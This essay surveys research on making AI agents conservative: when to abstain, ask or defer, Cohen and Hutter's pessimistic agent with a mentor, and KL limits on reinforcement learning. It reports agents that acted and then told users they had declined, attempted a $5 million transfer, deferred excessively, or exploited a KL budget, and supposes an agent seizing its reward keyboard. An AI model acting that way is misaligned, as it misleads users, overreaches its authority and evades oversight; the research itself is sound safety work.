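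Doing nothing is safe when the matter can wait, and leaving an email unsent overnight rarely does harm. It is dangerous when things are already in motion. A car on a motorway, for example, should slow down and pull over by default instead of switching off. But a default may not be safe outside the conditions in which people came to trust it, and pulling over is a bad idea on a bridge with no hard shoulder. Asking for help works if somebody who knows more than the system can answer in time. Human replies may be slow, as Plaut points out in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, so the agent also needs something safe to do while it waits.

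The timing of an abstention also matters. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel agent program told to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Some leading models cancelled first, then found no suitable seat and reported the problem. This left the traveller without a flight, whereas stopping before the cancellation would have done little harm.

Bajgar and Horenovsky make conservatism a formal requirement in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*. An AI system should generally prefer plans that people have already used and approved, or plans that it is highly confident are permissible, provided its confidence is well calibrated. They would block any plan whose risk of violating someone's rights exceeds a very low threshold, and penalise the rest in proportion to their risk. The threshold is not zero because almost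 every action carries some risk, so a system that had to avoid all risk would be paralysed.

They set the penalty for a violation at R/p, where R is the most the system could earn from its task. The formula makes sense only if p is the tolerable probability of violating the right, although they describe p as the probability with which the system should respect it. With R at 100 and p at 0.1%, the penalty is 100,000. A plan with a 0.2% risk of a violation has an expected penalty of 200, which no success at the task can outweigh. The formula also works only if R is finite, so they suggest capping what a system can earn from its main task.

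### Whether agents stop or ask

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) uses a version of Chow's reject option to decide when an agent should hand a decision to a person. If an error costs four times as much as the person's time, the agent should act only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Researchers gave eight models decisions such as predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel, and told them how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases. They estimated each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy below which it would hand the decision over, from how often it did so at each level of accuracy. The threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and about 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B the estimate exceeded 100%, which implies that it would hand over most decisions even when certain to be right.

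Telling Qwen3.5 9B that errors counted four times as much hardly helped unless the model also reasoned before deciding. With both, its share of correct decisions about handing over rose from 62% to 79%. Fine-tuning on worked calculations raised that share to almost 100%, even on a kind of task not in the training data. But the prompt stated the accuracy, so the model only had to copy a number and multiply. When the prompt left out that number, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%.

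In real work nobody supplies the number, and an agent may not discover what information it lacks until it has started. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation with 300 database and software tasks. Annotators put three to five gaps into each, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" with no definition of quick. The agents could question a simulated colleague, who answered only if the question addressed a gap. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed in at least one of three attempts, and the percentage of gaps it resolved by asking.

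| Model | Database: full information | Database: had to ask | Database: gaps resolved | Software: full information | Software: had to ask | Software: gaps resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 |

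The test is strict because a task counted as complete only if the agent resolved every gap. Still, the models could do most of the work, and they failed because they guessed instead of asking.

Claude found 61% of the gaps in a database task when it could access the database but 11% when it had only the task description, so asking everything at the start would not have solved the problem. Asking constantly uses up the time the agent was supposed to save, so Trinh and colleagues score agents on both the relevance of their questions and the share of gaps resolved. An agent that resolved four of five gaps with 50 questions, four of them relevant, would score 14.5%. Reinforcement learning on a similar score taught a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions and complete more tasks, and the improvement carried over between the two kinds of work.

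Liu and colleagues measured needless stopping and reckless acting together. They built 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version that the agent should carry out and a nearly identical one that it should decline or ask about. An agent scores on a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Of 17 models, the best were Gemini 3.1 Pro at 59.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, the models correctly handled 81% of the tasks they should carry out and 59% of those they should not. These models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

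The models were no more careful when their actions could cause lasting harm. They correctly held back on 58.5% of the tasks that would have changed something, such as sending an email, and on 61.8% of the requests that were only for information. In 115 runs, an agent acted or delivered what it should have withheld, then told the user that it had declined. Three models wrongly tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

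Simple instructions can make agents safer. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to quit a task whenever they could not rule out bad consequences or needed more information. Over 144 simulated tasks, average safety rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Merely mentioning that the agent could quit raised safety by 0.17. Plaut, one of the researchers, notes that they did not test a prompt that urged caution without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not account for all of the gain. Bonagiri and colleagues also call quitting a coarse response when a clarifying question would be enough.

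### Why unknown unknowns need another mechanism

A known unknown can trigger a conservative rule like "ask if confidence is below 75%" because the system has some sign of it, such as a missing date or a low estimate of its chance of being right. With an unknown unknown, the system is confident and wrong, so it acts without asking. Raising the threshold helps only if the error lowers the system's confidence at least a little.

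Plaut illustrates this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the right wall. It had learned to go right, and nothing in its training distinguished that goal from the intended goal of collecting the coin.

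Plaut and colleagues then let agents hand over to a more capable player, and compared methods for deciding when to do so. Several established methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help at random at the start of a level. Under one of the two best methods, the agent asked with a fixed probability at every step, so it was more likely to get help the longer it took. Plaut warns that this works because running to the wall is harmless in CoinRun; where pursuing the wrong goal does damage, help could come too late.

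More training cannot remove every such ambiguity. In another of Plaut's examples, a robot learns to make coffee on a clear worktop and later finds a vase in the way. Nothing in its training shows whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or irrelevant. Plaut therefore wants agents to treat unfamiliarity itself as a reason for caution, even if their preferred action looks fine.

Plaut and colleagues prove that this can work in principle. If knowledge carries over between similar situations, an agent can ask for help in situations unlike those it has seen and perform nearly as well as its mentor, while asking less and less often. This holds even when mistakes are irreparable, but the proof assumes that the agent can measure similarity perfectly. The CoinRun results suggest that current methods are far from being able to do so.

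An agent that uses worst-case reasoning considers every explanation that its experience leaves reasonably plausible, and avoids actions that would be disastrous under any of them. The coffee robot would leave the vase alone because breaking it is bad under one plausible explanation.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an ideal agent that reasons this way. The agent follows these steps each time it acts.

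1. The agent has a set of world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that would follow from its actions. It assigns every model a probability and updates these by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in.
2. It takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1. A higher β brings in more models and makes the agent more pessimistic.
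3. For every possible policy, it calculates the expected future reward under each of these models and notes the lowest figure. This is the policy's pessimistic value.
4. It selects the policy with the highest pessimistic value.
5. It decides whether to let a mentor act instead. The mentor may be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if the result beats its own pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, or if its own pessimistic value is zero.

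Without a mentor, such an agent might never learn that an untried action is safe, because pessimism discourages it from trying.

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a frozen pond or follow the pavement. It has three world-models, and rewards run from 0 to 1. For simplicity, it makes only one decision.

| | Probability | Cross the pond | Follow the pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick ice | 60% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
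| Rough ice | 30% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Thin ice, slush on the pavement | 10% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average over all three | | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Worst case, β = 0.5 (thick ice only) | | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Worst case, β = 0.8 (thick and rough ice) | | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Worst case, β = 0.95 (all three) | | 0 | 0.5 |

A robot that maximised average reward would cross the pond, and so would a mildly pessimistic one. At a β of 0.95, the set of models includes the thin-ice model, so the robot takes the pavement. The designer does not have to work out how bad it would be to lose the robot, because one model in the set that predicts disaster is enough to rule out the pond.

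Whether the robot defers depends on what it expects the mentor to do. Suppose β is 0.95 and the random margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2. If the robot expects the mentor to take the pavement, it defers 4.5% of the time. If it expects the mentor to cross the pond, it defers 19.5% of the time, since the mentor would do much better in the two likelier worlds. If the mentor crosses safely, this refutes the thin-ice model and the robot can cross too. If the pavement were also worth 0 in the thin-ice model, the robot would have no acceptable action and would always defer.

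The example also shows a weakness, because the robot ignores thin ice completely once its probability drops below 5% and the thin-ice model leaves the set. An agent that weighed every outcome by its probability would still take a 4% risk into account if the loss were large enough.

### What Cohen and Hutter prove

Their performance result compares the agent with its mentor. They assume that the true world is among the agent's world-models, that the mentor's real policy is among its mentor-models, and that the rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some positive minimum. Then, with probability 1, the value of the agent's own policy eventually falls short of the mentor's by no more than any given margin, however small, and the probability of deferring to the mentor tends to zero.

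The agent can also do better than the mentor. If a mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and the reward is 1 for heads and ½ for tails, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β. But the result puts no limit on how long the agent takes to reach this performance. Cohen and Hutter explain that no general limit on losses is possible, because some environments contain traps that an agent can never recover from.

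The safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, for example the deletion of a hospital's records. The agent's world-models must include every model that a computer can run within certain limits of time and memory, and checking whether E has happened must fit within those limits as well. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is then at least

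1 − (1 − β)/w

where w is the agent's initial probability for a particular pessimistic model. That model matches the true world until E happens and then predicts zero reward for ever.

The proof depends on this "twin" of the true world. Until E happens, the two make identical predictions, so evidence can't favor one over the other. The true model's probability is unlikely to fall far below its starting point, so with a high enough β the twin stays in the agent's set. Any action that would cause E then has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent chooses something else, or defers if every option has a value of zero.

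This is how worst-case reasoning deals with unknown unknowns. The designers need only an upper limit on how computationally hard the disaster is to recognise. They do not have to name or define it, and the agent does not have to be uncertain about it.

### The price of pessimism

The required β can be as high as 99.999999%, if w is one in a million and the aim is to guarantee a 99% chance of avoiding E. A set of models that large is likely to contain a disastrous one for almost any new action. Cohen admits in a forum post, also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), that it is unclear how useful the agent would be once it was pessimistic enough to be safe. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah says it might always defer. A long period of supervised practice would help, because the true model and its twin would both gain probability before the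 agent began to act alone.

Cohen suspects that much less pessimism would be enough to prevent some important failures. Suppose an agent has two theories about its rewards. One is that they reflect how satisfied its operators are, and the other is that they depend on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An agent that believed the keyboard theory might seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that considered both theories would expect this to displease the operators, so its worst-case reward would be higher if it did its job. Both theories are fairly probable, so a moderate β is enough to include them. Cohen offers this as an intuitive argument, not a proof.

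The safety guarantee is also limited. It covers only the first occurrence of an event, so once the mentor has deleted the records, the theorem does not rule out the agent deleting them later. It covers only actions that cause E immediately. An action that leads to E months later counts as a separate event, which may be too hard to recognise within the computational limits. The guarantee also applies to good events, so the same caution could keep an agent from being the first to try a valuable treatment.

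The most serious difficulty is the assumption that the agent's set of models includes the true world. Cohen and Hutter call this assumption harmless if the set contains all computable models, but no real computer could run an agent that considered them all. A set small enough to compute with may omit the true world, and then the guarantee no longer holds. Worst-case reasoning therefore protects only against possibilities that the agent's models describe, including those it considers unlikely. As a practical substitute, Cohen suggests an adversary that searches for a simple world-model consistent with past observations in which the agent's plan turns out badly. It is unknown whether the safety results would still hold under this approximation.

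### Staying close to a trusted policy

A more practical form of conservatism keeps the system close to what people have already approved. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* gives the example of an AI that must make a burrito after seeing five good ones. The simplest rule that separates burritos from other things may admit a poisonous burrito. A conservative rule admits as little as possible while remaining simple. A conservative planner would buy ingredients from a shop instead of inventing a machine to assemble them, and would flag any unusual step for the user to check. However, a powerful optimiser may still find a dangerous option that the rule admits.

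*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can happen with the KL penalty, which keeps a model near its starting point, or "base policy". For language models, the base policy is usually a model that has learned to predict human text. The penalty, measured in nats, rises as the new policy becomes easier to tell apart from the base policy. If the base policy would do something with probability q, doing it with certainty uses up ln(1/q) nats. A budget of 10 nats therefore lets the new policy always do something that the base policy would do about once in 22,000 times.

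A limit on KL divergence from the base policy can fail because that policy only imitates the people the designers trust. It gives a small probability to behaviour it cannot rule out, even though those people might never behave that way. An agent that seeks out such behaviour stays close to the base policy, but its KL divergence from the people is infinite.

New situations make this worse. An ideal Bayesian imitator has to consider the theory that people will act as usual until some new event occurs and then do whatever maximises the agent's reward. No data from before the event can refute this theory. Cohen and colleagues prove that the budget an agent needs to switch to a nearly reward-maximising policy depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that can describe the event and the goal. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have not yet happened,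 and it does this extremely slowly.

The same kind of irrefutable theory makes the pessimistic agent cautious, because that agent lets its most pessimistic theory about the world rule out actions. The imitator instead averages over theories about people, which leaves a small probability that an optimiser can exploit.

To test whether something similar happens in practice, the researchers trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, served as the base policy and also played the student. The agent earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded, and an empty reply counted as neutral, worth 0.5. When its total divergence from the base policy was limited to 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. Most of the divergence came at the start, and staying silent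 after that added little. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the original model's teaching as better 89% of the time. The agent was silent no less often when the same limit covered a longer conversation, so developers should look at the total divergence and not only the average per word.

In the experiment, an agent used a small budget to turn an imitator towards simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show. This supports part of the theory, but the full argument also depends on the policies with the highest rewards being generally simple, which the experiment does not show.

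The proposed remedy again uses worst-case reasoning and a mentor. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted person assigns to it. Suppose one model gives braking 90% and swerving 10%, while another gives each 50%. The imitator then brakes with probability 50%, swerves with probability 10%, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 40%. If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, staying close to this imitator constrains an agent at least as tightly as staying close to the person would.

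Cohen and colleagues could not test the remedy because nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of it. Several separately trained models might stand in for the full set of plausible ones, but the researchers are reluctant to rely on that where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is strong reason to think the models cover every relevant possibility.
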